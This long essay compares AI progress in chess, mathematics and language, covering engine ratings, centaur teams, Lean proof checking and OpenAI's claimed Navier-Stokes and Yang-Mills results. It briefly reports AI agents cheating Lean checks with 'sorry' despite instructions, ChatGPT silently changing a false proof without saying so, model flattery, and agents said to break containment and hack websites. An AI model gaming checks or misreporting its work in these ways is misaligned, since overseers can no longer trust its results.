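Neither machine could do anything except play. Deep Blue's chips generated chess moves and scored positions, and AlphaZero's trained network took a chess position as input and produced an evaluation of it. But AlphaZero's learning method could be applied more widely than the network. DeepMind had developed it from AlphaGo, which had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016. The method works where a computer can easily run an enormous number of trials and determine each result with certainty, and few kinds of work meet those conditions.

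A chess engine plays superbly but offers no explanation beyond a numerical evaluation and a line of moves. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, describes language models as poor players that can talk fluently about a game but often invent the reasons for a move.

### How far ahead the engines are

Chess players measure strength with the Elo system, which turns the difference between two ratings into a prediction. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

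E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 0.76, close to the 75 per cent that Hoekenga quotes as a rule of thumb.

The Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen has reached 2882, the highest rating of any person. Anicker gives 3642 for the engine Stockfish in April 2025. Under the Elo formula, this 760-point difference gives Carlsen an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(760/400)), or about 0.012 points per game. In a hundred games he could expect a little over one point, perhaps from two or three draws and no wins.

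The formula can also convert a score into a rating lead. Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of 6 in 1997, or 0.583 per game, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 points. Six games are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that the match was much closer than one would be today.

The figure of 0.012 warrants some caution because the two ratings come from separate pools. Carlsen earned his by playing people, while engines get theirs by playing other engines. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change the predictions for games between engines. Ratings can differ even between two human pools. In 1978 Levy was rated about 2360 on the international scale, and he reckoned his rating would have been about 2510 on the American one.

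Only a very large error would change the conclusion. Even if Stockfish's rating were 200 points too high for a fair comparison with Carlsen's, Carlsen could expect to score only about four points in a hundred games.

### When the human partner stopped helping

Losing to Deep Blue gave Kasparov the idea of having people and programs play as partners. In León, Spain, in 1998, he and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov each played with a computer beside the board, a format Kasparov called advanced chess. He hoped to combine human planning with a computer's ability to avoid simple blunders. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

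The idea of a human-machine team was about twenty years old by then. In the late 1970s Levy played a game against the programmer David Slate, who had help from his own program, Chess 4.7. Slate and the program were each weaker than Levy, and he won easily.

The best known success for such teams, also called centaurs, came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Grandmasters with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, but the winners were two American amateurs with three computers. Kasparov thought their skill at directing the programs to examine the right positions in depth outweighed both the grandmasters' knowledge of chess and the other teams' faster machines. He may be right, but a single tournament cannot show how much of the amateurs' success came from their method and how much from luck.

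Levy was just as convinced that year that a top grandmaster with a program was stronger than either alone. When his interviewer for the Computer History Museum asked by how much, he guessed about 100 rating points and said he knew of no scientific study. Under the Elo formula, 100 points would give the team an expected score of 0.64 per game against a partner playing alone. A few years of progress in engines could erase that useful advantage.

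Eventually people could no longer improve an engine's play. Anicker writes that by 2017 human intervention could only make an engine play worse, though he does not cite a match that proves it for that year. His other evidence is statements by two players. In 2023 the German grandmaster Vincent Keymer, one of the world's top 20 players, said that people could no longer correct engines. During the 2024 world championship match, a former challenger for the title said that ten years earlier he would happily have taken on a supercomputer with a normal laptop and his own knowledge, but that he now doubted he would add anything even to a supercomputer. These statements place the change between about 2014 and 2023. AlphaZero and Leela, which arrived in the middle of that period, are a good explanation for it because they took over the strategic judgement that people had still been contributing.

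Anicker uses this history to divide the relation between people and machines into four phases. In the first, programs were too weak to be worth consulting. In the second, from the 1980s, players who used them to prepare openings or analyze complicated positions did better than players who did not. In the third, after 1997, the machine was stronger overall, but a person could still improve its decisions. In the fourth, which began with the neural network engines, people could no longer improve them.

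About twenty years therefore passed between Kasparov's defeat and the time when human help no longer improved a machine's play. Those years are encouraging for anyone who expects people to go on working alongside better machines, but because they ended, the 2005 tournament should not be treated as a general law. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that better tools make people more capable held for human-machine teams for a time, and it still holds for players who train with engines and then compete without them, but it no longer holds for someone who only wants the best move.

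### Who decides what a good move is

When people stopped improving the engines' moves, they also lost the authority to judge those moves. Anicker traced this change through 271 hours of live commentary (2.2 million words) from between 2013 and 2024. The commentary covered five world championship matches and six Candidates tournaments, which decide who challenges the champion. He searched the transcripts for words such as "engine", "computer" and "human", and read the passages containing them. He also followed chess forums, interviews and talks by players and developers.

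In 2013 the commentators at the world championship match worked without engines, explaining on air that they wanted to give the human view. Although they were strong players, any viewer with a laptop could find out within seconds when they had misjudged a position. But showing the engine's preferred moves would have turned the broadcast into a test of whether the players could find them.

Broadcasters settled on a compromise in 2014, an evaluation bar beside the board that shows how strongly the engine favours one side but not which move it recommends. When a player blunders, the bar moves sharply and the commentators have to work out why. They usually look at the bar before forming an opinion, and take back what they have said if it moves the wrong way. Anicker describes the commentator and the bar as a hybrid in which the person tries to make sense of the machine's evaluation.

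Players accept the same standard. They now talk about the "accuracy" of a game, meaning how closely somebody's moves match an engine's choices, a concept unknown in chess a few years ago. They call a move a mistake if it lowers the engine's evaluation slightly and a blunder if it lowers it a lot. Anicker argues that chess, which once had rival schools with their own principles of good play, now has only one because everybody can consult the same engines.

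His word counts are weaker evidence than these changes in practice. Commentators called a move good "practically speaking" 24 times and "from a human point of view" five times, which he reads as an admission that only engines can call a move good without qualification. But 24 times in 271 hours is about once every 11 hours, and chess players may well have used such phrases before engines were strong. The corpus also contains no world championship commentary from 2016 or 2017, just before AlphaZero appeared. Millions of ordinary players can see the evaluation bar and an accuracy score after their own games, and that evidence doesn't depend on interpreting a phrase.

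Anicker writes that players are "epistemically enslaved" once an engine is running. He is right that they have no means of disputing its evaluation of a position, but people have handed over only the judgement of moves. Players still decide when to run the engine, which openings suit them and whether a correct line is too complicated to attempt, and officials decide the rules, the time limits and who may consult a machine.

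### Playing people after studying machines

Professional players now prepare with engines but must play without them. Jacobs reports that the first 10 to 20 moves often come from memory, because both players have checked the same lines with the same software and know they lead to equal positions. Preparation can also shock an opponent, as when one French grandmaster faced a computer-prepared sacrifice 18 moves into his favourite opening.

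The German trainer Jan Gustafsson calls the habit of accepting whatever the engine suggests "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays the engine's top move. A player who memorises moves this way can be lost as soon as the opponent does something unexpected. A commentator at the 2024 title match described a terrible disconnect between a player's computer preparation and the player's own understanding. The pupils in Turkey who copied answers from GPT Base had much the same trouble in their exam.

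Many people feared that this preparation would lead to endless draws. In the 2018 world championship match, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 classical games (the slow format) over more than 50 hours, and faster tie-break games decided the title. Jacobs reports that draw rates among top players have risen. After another exhausting title match in 2021, Carlsen declined to defend his championship again. He turned to shorter games, in which people make more mistakes, and promoted freestyle chess, which shuffles the starting position so that memorised openings are almost useless. Its players get no computer help, unlike those in the 2005 freestyle tournament.

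Younger players have also begun deliberately choosing moves that the engine rates slightly lower but that their opponents are unlikely to have studied. In the 2024 Candidates tournament, the 18-year-old Indian grandmaster Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa answered a well-known opening with a move that engines had long rated as inferior. Peter Leko, a former challenger for the world title who was commentating, had not seen it in 25 years. The opponent had to work out his replies during the game, and Praggnanandhaa won.

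This tactic may explain why the best players have become slightly less precise in recent years. Merim Bilalić and two colleagues found the decline in a 2024 study of computers and elite players but could not explain it. Anicker, who reports the finding, thinks that players are straying from the engine's lines on purpose. The examples from the Candidates tournament fit this explanation, but he does not test it against the games. To support it, a test would have to show that the imprecise moves come early, as planned surprises, rather than late in the game, when players are tired. If he is right, accuracy scores underrate some good decisions, because they compare moves with perfect play without accounting for how hard the position is for the opponent.

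Bilalić and his colleagues also found that players are becoming grandmasters at ever younger ages. Bobby Fischer won the title at 15 in 1958, a record that lasted until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12, and in 2024 the 18-year-old Gukesh Dommaraju became the youngest world champion. Kasparov credits strong software, which gives children a top-class opponent at home, and databases of millions of games, which help them learn patterns faster. He adds that countries with few coaches can now produce prodigies, such as Carlsen from Norway. Experienced masters lost authority as engines gave young players in remote places something close to a world-class trainer. It is hard to separate the effect of engines from that of databases and online opponents, because all three spread over the same decades.

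The same cheap software made cheating easy. In 1997 Kasparov accused Deep Blue's owners of secretly using a human player, which was plausible because a grandmaster could still have improved the machine's play. Today players are suspected of secretly using machines. By 2010 a $50 home program could easily beat most grandmasters, and websites were already using statistical checks to catch players whose moves looked like a computer's. Competitive chess now depends on preventing players from getting computer help. Organisers can search players at a tournament, but they have far less control over someone playing at home.

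### More people watching, and more ways to earn a living

The public has stayed interested in chess, although some people predicted after 1997 that it would not. Anicker describes a field with more tournaments, bigger prize funds and a much wider audience than before. Spectators used to study important games weeks later in magazines, and needed considerable skill to follow them. Now an evaluation bar on the screen lets a beginner see at once that the champion has made a terrible mistake.

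This audience has created new kinds of work. Some presenters who are not especially strong players use engine analysis to turn a game into a story. Some professionals earn more from video than from prizes, and one elite player said in 2024 that he would not have entered the Candidates tournament if he couldn't make videos about his games. Chess.com, the largest platform, pays commentators and runs events with prize funds comparable to those of FIDE, the international federation. To keep viewers interested, organisers have tried heart-rate monitors and a booth where players can explain their thinking to the audience mid-game.

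The growth has several causes. Streaming sites would probably have brought in some of these viewers even if engines had stayed weak, and Anicker gives much of the credit to video, platforms and professional presentation. His evidence is also qualitative. It shows new occupations and higher ambitions, but does not measure how many people make a living from chess or how the money is split between a few stars and everyone else. Some work for trainers has probably disappeared, since talented children no longer need a professional so early.

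Machines had created jobs in chess long before they were unbeatable. Levy's bet made him famous enough for Texas Instruments to hire him in 1977 to help with a chess program. He used the money to start a software business, and later worked on perhaps 100 programs for chess computers made in the Far East. Kasparov lent his name to eight of the models he beat in 1985.

Chess has also come to mean something different to people. A century ago the German master Siegbert Tarrasch placed it on the border between game, art and science. Engines now do the science, since a human player can hardly hope to discover a truth about chess before a program does. People who came to chess to search for truth have therefore lost more than those who came to compete. For the public, the contest has become more important, and viewers value watching two people suffer and recover for its own sake rather than for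 the quality of the moves.

### Why so little changed outside chess

These changes had little effect outside chess, because few people outside the game needed better moves. The engines also didn't cause a crisis of control, since an engine only outputs a judgement about a chess position, which people can ignore. Hsu and his fellow engineers had expected related techniques to advance network design, chemical modelling and even the analysis of language, but IBM shut the Deep Blue project down soon after it won.

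Supporters of the normal technology view can point out that one of the most complete victories of machines over human skill caused no general upheaval. This is limited evidence for their view, because we can infer little about a machine with many skills from an engine that can only play chess. Supporters of the transformative view can point out that the human partner of a chess engine went from essential to useless in twenty years. They would still have to show that this can happen in work where a machine can't practice millions of times and learn each result immediately.

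Mathematics is closer to chess in this respect than most work is. A proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check every step of one written in a precise enough language.

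## Mathematics: from contest problems to open research questions

### How a computer checks a proof

Many contest problems have a single number as their answer, so a computer can mark a solution by comparing it with the answer key. This check is quick, but it misses bad reasoning that reaches the right number. Mathematicians want a proof, a series of steps that leads from accepted facts to a new one, and a long proof can take another expert months to check.

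Proof assistants automate the checking. The one that matters most in recent AI work is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Take the fact that two even numbers always add up to an even number. The author types this statement, and Lean displays it as the goal. The next line uses the assumption that the first number, a, is even, which means that a = m + m for some whole number m. Another line does the same for the second number, b = n + n. The author then proposes m + n as half of the total, and Lean replaces the goal with an equation that still needs a proof:

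a + b = (m + n) + (m + n)

The last line cites rules of arithmetic that turn one side into the other. If the author had proposed m + n + 1, Lean would have rejected the last line and shown the equation it could not prove. TechSpot points out that a language model can make flawed reasoning sound convincing in ordinary prose, but persuasive wording does not affect Lean's check.

The same check can train a model. The model writes many attempted proofs, and engineers run each one through Lean and adjust the network to make the kinds of steps found in successful attempts more likely. As with AlphaZero's games, no person has to judge the result. But a proof with one small gap fails just as nonsense does, so the model learns little from problems it never solves.

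An AI model can also learn to exploit loopholes. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that lets an author temporarily leave a step unproved, so anyone using Lean to check proofs has to forbid it. Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean and found that 14% cheated after being told not to, according to The Next Web.

### What Lean does not check

Lean checks the statement that somebody typed, which may differ from the one they meant. Suppose someone mistakenly states a theorem about every number that is greater than 3 and less than 2. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any claim about such numbers. A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, but can skip the proof.

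Passing Lean's check also doesn't show that an accompanying proof in English is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement and asked for the argument in Lean. The statement was that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a Lean proof that passed. A user who looked only at the result would have thought the original argument was sound.

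Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate mathematical prose into Lean faithfully in every case. Their argument doesn't rule out a faithful translation of any particular paper, but it means that somebody has to compare the two versions.

Lean also does not check whether a theorem is worth proving. It accepts a proof that 7,919 + 2 = 7,921 just as it accepts a proof that solves a famous problem.

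### From the Olympiad to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for the world's best secondary school pupils. In 2025, an OpenAI model and a Google DeepMind model both reached gold-medal scores. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's answers for the company, while the contest's coordinators marked DeepMind's. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Its developers told Scientific American that this was progress, because earlier models would have made up an answer.

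Terence Tao, who holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned at the time that such self-reported results depend heavily on method (Tao, 2025). If a company lets a model make a thousand attempts and submits the best, the test differs from the one a pupil sits alone in an exam room. The same caution applies to the 2026 contest in Shanghai, where several models scored a perfect 42, as did only 1% of the pupils. The mathematician Peter Lynch, who reported those scores in The Irish Times, does not say who marked them.

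Olympiad problems have known solutions that fit on a few pages. The research organisation Epoch AI built a harder test, FrontierMath Tier 4, from research-level problems whose answers a computer can mark. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the test's 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had since corrected errors across FrontierMath and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. Those errors could have led to an early model's correct answer being marked wrong, but corrections alone could hardly explain so large a rise.

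Unsolved problems are a better test of research, but a problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found the solutions in ten existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website of Erdős problems, had listed those problems as open because he did not know of a solution. He called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to *AI and Math State of the Art*, a briefing on the field. In January 2026 OpenAI and the start-up Harmonic said their systems had solved an Erdős problem, and some mathematicians again saw a resemblance to earlier human work.

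In May 2026 an OpenAI model persuaded many doubters by disproving a conjecture of Erdős. In 1946 he had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the number of pairs can grow as the number of points rises, and the model proved that limit wrong. The website Tech Jack Solutions, relying on secondary reports, names Bloom and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers among the outside mathematicians who wrote a companion paper verifying the proof. Bloom's involvement adds a lot of credibility because he had exposed the false claim seven months before.

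The pace then increased. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on open problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each with a Lean proof. The company said finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then wrote the papers with the help of the same model.

### One result in detail: the Navier-Stokes equations

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a far more famous result. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them for aircraft design and weather forecasts. The main equation is Newton's second law applied to each small piece of fluid:

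∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

The left side is the acceleration of the piece, where u is its velocity. The right side gives the forces on it, from differences in the pressure p, from friction inside the fluid (with strength ν), and from any outside force f. For about 90 years nobody knew whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. A real fluid cannot, so the equations would stop describing one if that happened.

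In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Under the official rules, a proof of any one of four statements counts as a solution. Two of the statements are that the motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts. The other two, which OpenAI claims to have proved, are that the motion can break down when a smooth outside force acts.

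Rearranging the equation shows why a force helps:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u

Anyone can write down a motion that reaches infinite speed and calculate the force it requires. Normally that force also becomes infinite, which the problem does not allow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) uses a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. The terms on the right each grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. The vortex also shrinks fast enough to keep its energy finite. Energy depends on the square of the speed, so if the speed doubles while the volume falls to an eighth, the energy falls by half.

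OpenAI's researchers chose the problem and directed the search. They began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Problems, and gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of AI agents. Nearly 100 agents soon solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier-Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used another AI tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents finished 88 hours after the start. In its account, OpenAI mentions no mathematical step that a person supplied during the search.

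The number of agents may matter less than it appears to. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown guessed that collaboration between agents contributed less than 10% of the success. He mainly credited the underlying model and the time it could spend on the problem. Nobody has run the experiment with one agent or a thousand for comparison.

Mathematicians had also made earlier progress on such problems. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a promising approach over several years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for the AI company Anthropic, had just solved a version of the Euler problem. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting their method after hearing about their progress. OpenAI denies having seen their work.

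OpenAI first described its method as similar to the Spanish pair's. By October, several groups of experts reading the proof thought it took a different route, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, which cites Scientific American. If the experts are right, OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Problem without fully understanding how it worked.

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce a version that Lean accepted. Bastounis and colleagues found that this version differs from the 166-page paper. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change), whereas the Lean code needs five, which makes the code's claim weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. The researchers do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach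 to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

So there are good grounds to believe the theorem, but the Lean check does not cover the paper that people are trying to read. The Clay Institute requires publication in an approved outlet and then at least two years of scrutiny before it will award the prize, which OpenAI says it won't claim. The version without an outside force, which interests mathematicians more, is still open.

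### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In late November Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A wrong sign had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two relied on it. The company revised another 14. These 17 manuscripts are a small fraction of the total, but they reflect only the errors found almost immediately.

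Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that Lean has not checked. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. Only seven struck him as relevant and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Opinions of the writing also varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some texts as AI rubbish that he would have deleted if a stranger had emailed them, while Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the ones he read cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release as a whole began a new era and mattered more than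 Navier-Stokes.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the model solves most problems of a certain kind or only a few by luck. Several mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the questions, because they were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that nobody at OpenAI was likely to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, people are no longer the only ones choosing research questions.

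On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released the model's work on two of them, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. The third concerns the Yang-Mills problem, another of the Clay Institute's seven. OpenAI said its model had solved the first of the problem's two parts by proving that a theory physicists use every day is mathematically consistent. On 10 November a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, stated the right problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

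At the start of December 2026, Lean proofs support both Millennium claims, but neither written proof has passed ordinary review. Most of the October manuscripts have neither a Lean proof nor a referee's report.

### Was this the agreed sign to take alarm?

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named two warning signs of dangerous AI: AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium ones. He thinks both have now happened, so anyone who once accepted the test ought to accept the result. He calls it a "shell game" when people respond to each achievement by naming a harder one.

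His demand for consistency is fair, and Hofstadter met it by openly revising his view of chess. But chess also showed that a machine can pass a test without the general intelligence people thought it required, and the sceptics of 2006 may have misjudged the Millennium Problems in the same way. Success in mathematics is stronger evidence of general intelligence than success in chess was, because the systems now proving theorems are language models that can also write software and argue in prose.

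The mathematics is weaker evidence about control. OpenAI's agents worked in a monitored system on problems that researchers had given them, and solving an equation does not show that a machine has escaped human control. Aaronson's case for alarm about control has to rest on the hacking incidents. His case for a fast upheaval also needs more support. He writes that the Singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed", and that he still unloads his own dishwasher. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that description, since they expect daily life to change long after the inventions arrive.

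Aaronson is most persuasive about his own profession. He doesn't expect that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem, and he no longer knows what career advice to give his graduate students.

### Why people might still need to understand

Nine days after Aaronson's essay, Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, gave the opposite advice in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a post on Tao's blog. Sahai accepts that AI systems already produce "beautiful new ideas" and that everyone will soon know how it feels to be unable to keep up. He still wants many more mathematicians, working in groups that might spend a year on a single discovery made by a machine.

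Sahai imagines an AI that proposes a one-terawatt fusion power plant based on principles no person has thought of. The AI might prove that the plant is safe, but the proof would hold only within a model and could not show that the model describes real steel and plasma. People would have to examine the model and the experiments behind it before approving construction.

This begins as a good argument about correctness. It extends the weakness of Lean from formal statements to the physical world, where nobody can write down everything that matters. But its strength depends on people being better than machines at spotting what a model omits, and Sahai concedes that human involvement does not automatically improve a technical decision. In chess it eventually made decisions worse. Sahai then considers the reply that AI could also check the model and decide whether to build. He calls this a serious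 position but rejects it because enormously consequential decisions would rest on reasons that no human community understands. By then he is defending human agency, a value that would matter even if the machine were always right.

Tao's own case has the same two parts. In an October talk, summarised in IT之家's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*, he said that people who hand their thinking to AI can no longer be sure that its solution is the one they wanted. In power grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design, he warned, an AI could satisfy the mathematical model perfectly by exploiting a gap in it. Tao considers the danger smaller in pure mathematics, where software can check the proofs. Engineers could test his worry about infrastructure by comparing the errors in designs that people had examined closely with the errors in designs they had only run through a checker.

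In pure mathematics, Tao means something different. At Harvard in November, he said that mathematicians had lived for millennia with "proof scarcity", and that AI supplies proofs in a way that "does not produce human understanding", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*. That is a loss if the purpose of the subject is for people to see why theorems are true, but not if it is just to collect true theorems. Tao also makes the practical argument that understanding leads to new questions and methods. That argument would weaken if machines became good at those too, but the argument that human understanding is valuable in itself would remain.

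Neither argument shows that anyone will pay for more mathematicians. Sahai argues that AI won't let fewer people do the work, because deep understanding takes human time however good the tools are. But a government would still have to decide that it wanted that understanding, and a company in a hurry might accept the Lean certificate without it.

The Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics (June 2026) treats the change as something for the profession to manage. It covers research, education, publishing and funding, and makes recommendations to mathematicians, organisations and policymakers. One recommendation, quoted by Collas (2026), is that mathematicians have a responsibility to "engage in public discourse" and explain results obtained with AI. The declaration's approach is compatible with Aaronson's alarm, but it assumes that mathematicians still have some influence over what happens.

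In September, more than 8,000 people signed a statement criticising OpenAI for announcing its Navier-Stokes result before writing it up properly or crediting earlier work. An independent advisory group that includes Tao then published recommendations for greater openness. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

### Jobs, refereeing and training

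The evidence about jobs so far consists of individual decisions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that some mathematicians have left universities for OpenAI, Google or start-ups that specialise in mathematical AI. Jacob Tsimerman announced a temporary move to OpenAI to work on AI safety on the day he received the Fields Medal, and said in a podcast that he was grieving for his field. These moves show where the money and excitement are, but not whether universities are hiring fewer mathematicians. Professors with permanent posts would be among the last to be affected by such a cut. In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), however, Avigad describes his colleagues' reactions on blogs as generally positive, though all of them expect their daily work to change.

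AI has already changed what the work means to people. In 2025, an amateur mathematician named van Doorn hurried to finish his projects on Erdős problems while he was still better than the machines. He told Quanta Magazine that he wanted the results "to be mine". People still compete at chess because an audience wants to watch them play, but mathematics has no comparable audience, and proving a theorem that a machine has already proved brings little credit.

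Refereeing has changed. Tao once predicted that computers would check papers and return an error message for any step they could not follow, according to Quanta Magazine's *Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. The Yang-Mills committee worked much like that. Its five members compared a formal statement with the problem, left Lean to check the logic, and finished about two weeks after the announcement. Few papers get such attention. The October release came with a guide of about 40 pages, and one mathematician found just reading the summaries overwhelming. The time it took to write papers used to limit their number, but when a model writes hundreds at once, the limit becomes how quickly referees can check them.

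Training mathematicians presents the same difficulty as in the Turkish school, where pupils who let a chatbot solve their problems learned less. Doctoral students learn research largely by struggling with problems that are hard but within reach, and those are the problems a model can now solve most easily. Tao advises students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose. He gives AI most of his coding and literature searches and does the mathematics himself. This choice is easier for someone who already has the skill than for a student who must decide whether to spend ten years acquiring it.

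### What has reached science and industry

Most of the practical benefits are still hopes. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggested that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. But the most famous results concern questions that practitioners had managed without answering. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, the finding that the Navier-Stokes equations can break down does not make planes unsafe, because it does not affect the conditions in which engineers use the equations. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang-Mills problem, called OpenAI's proof a very important milestone but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work. He expects more from a solution to the second part of the problem, which he guesses is "pretty far off".

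The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis could matter sooner, because programmers had treated some tasks in biology and database management as unavoidably slow. Faster methods may now be possible, but somebody still has to find ones that work on real data.

Tao expects AI's skill at mathematics to have effects outside the field before most of the theorems do. In Prospect's *Meet the 'Mozart of maths'*, he says that breaking into a secure server is quite similar to solving a hard mathematical problem, and he sees a serious risk of a major outage of the internet or the banking system within about a year. An intruder can tell at once whether an attempt has worked, much as a mathematician can with Lean, whereas most of what people say and write to one another can't be tested this way.

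## Language: translation, persuasion and forecasting

A chess engine takes a chess position and returns a move, while a language model accepts any text. One program can therefore translate a contract, argue about tax policy and estimate who will win an election. Users switch between these jobs by typing a different request, which nobody could do with a calculator or Deep Blue.

### How a language model is made

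Engineers start with an enormous collection of books, websites and program code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The neural network receives a passage and has to predict the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of p. Its penalty is

loss = −ln(p)

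A probability of 0.1 for the right token gives a penalty of 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of only about 0.1. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's billions of numerical settings in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves to the next passage.

Nobody chooses which skills the network acquires this way, but many skills reduce the penalty. Some web pages contain an English sentence followed by its French translation, and a network that can translate will predict the French better than one that can't. Similarly, some ability at arithmetic helps the network predict a page of worked sums.

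At this stage the model only continues text. It might follow a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. So engineers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, many of them written by people. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model to produce the kind people prefer. This makes the model much more useful, but it can also lead the model to flatter users, since people often prefer an answer that agrees with them.

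Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own successful attempts, such as proofs that pass Lean. It works for other tasks too, as long as something can score the attempts. The people who compare answers can do the scoring, but when a result is either right or wrong, a computer can do it far more cheaply. This is one reason for the rapid gains in mathematics and code.

### What text gives access to

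Most office workers spend their day reading and writing e-mails, forms and reports. Because a language model can read and write, the same model can attempt part of almost every office job. With other software that turns speech into text and carries out written commands, it can also work with phone calls and databases.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe this development as a ladder of generality. With each step up, programmers need less effort to get a computer to do something new. Developing a translation program once took a research team years, but language models have made it "relatively trivial".

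They deny that the ladder leads directly to automated office work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mainly tests memory of the law. The ability to prepare legal filings would matter far more to the profession, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about what a good filing looks like. Organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which client hates phone calls, so a model couldn't learn it even from all of a law firm's files.

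### Are these steps on one ladder?

The linguist Emily Bender thinks it is a confusion to treat the cases from chess to chatbots as one series. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, translate, transcribe speech and generate text. "Even if some of them use similar components, they are all purpose-built," she writes. Giving them one name suggests a single thing that learns flexibly, and she considers that suggestion part of the marketing.

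She is right about most of her list. Deep Blue contributed nothing to machine translation, and AlphaZero's trained network can't process text. Anyone who argues that machines will master law because they mastered chess is relying on the fact that different systems share the label "AI".

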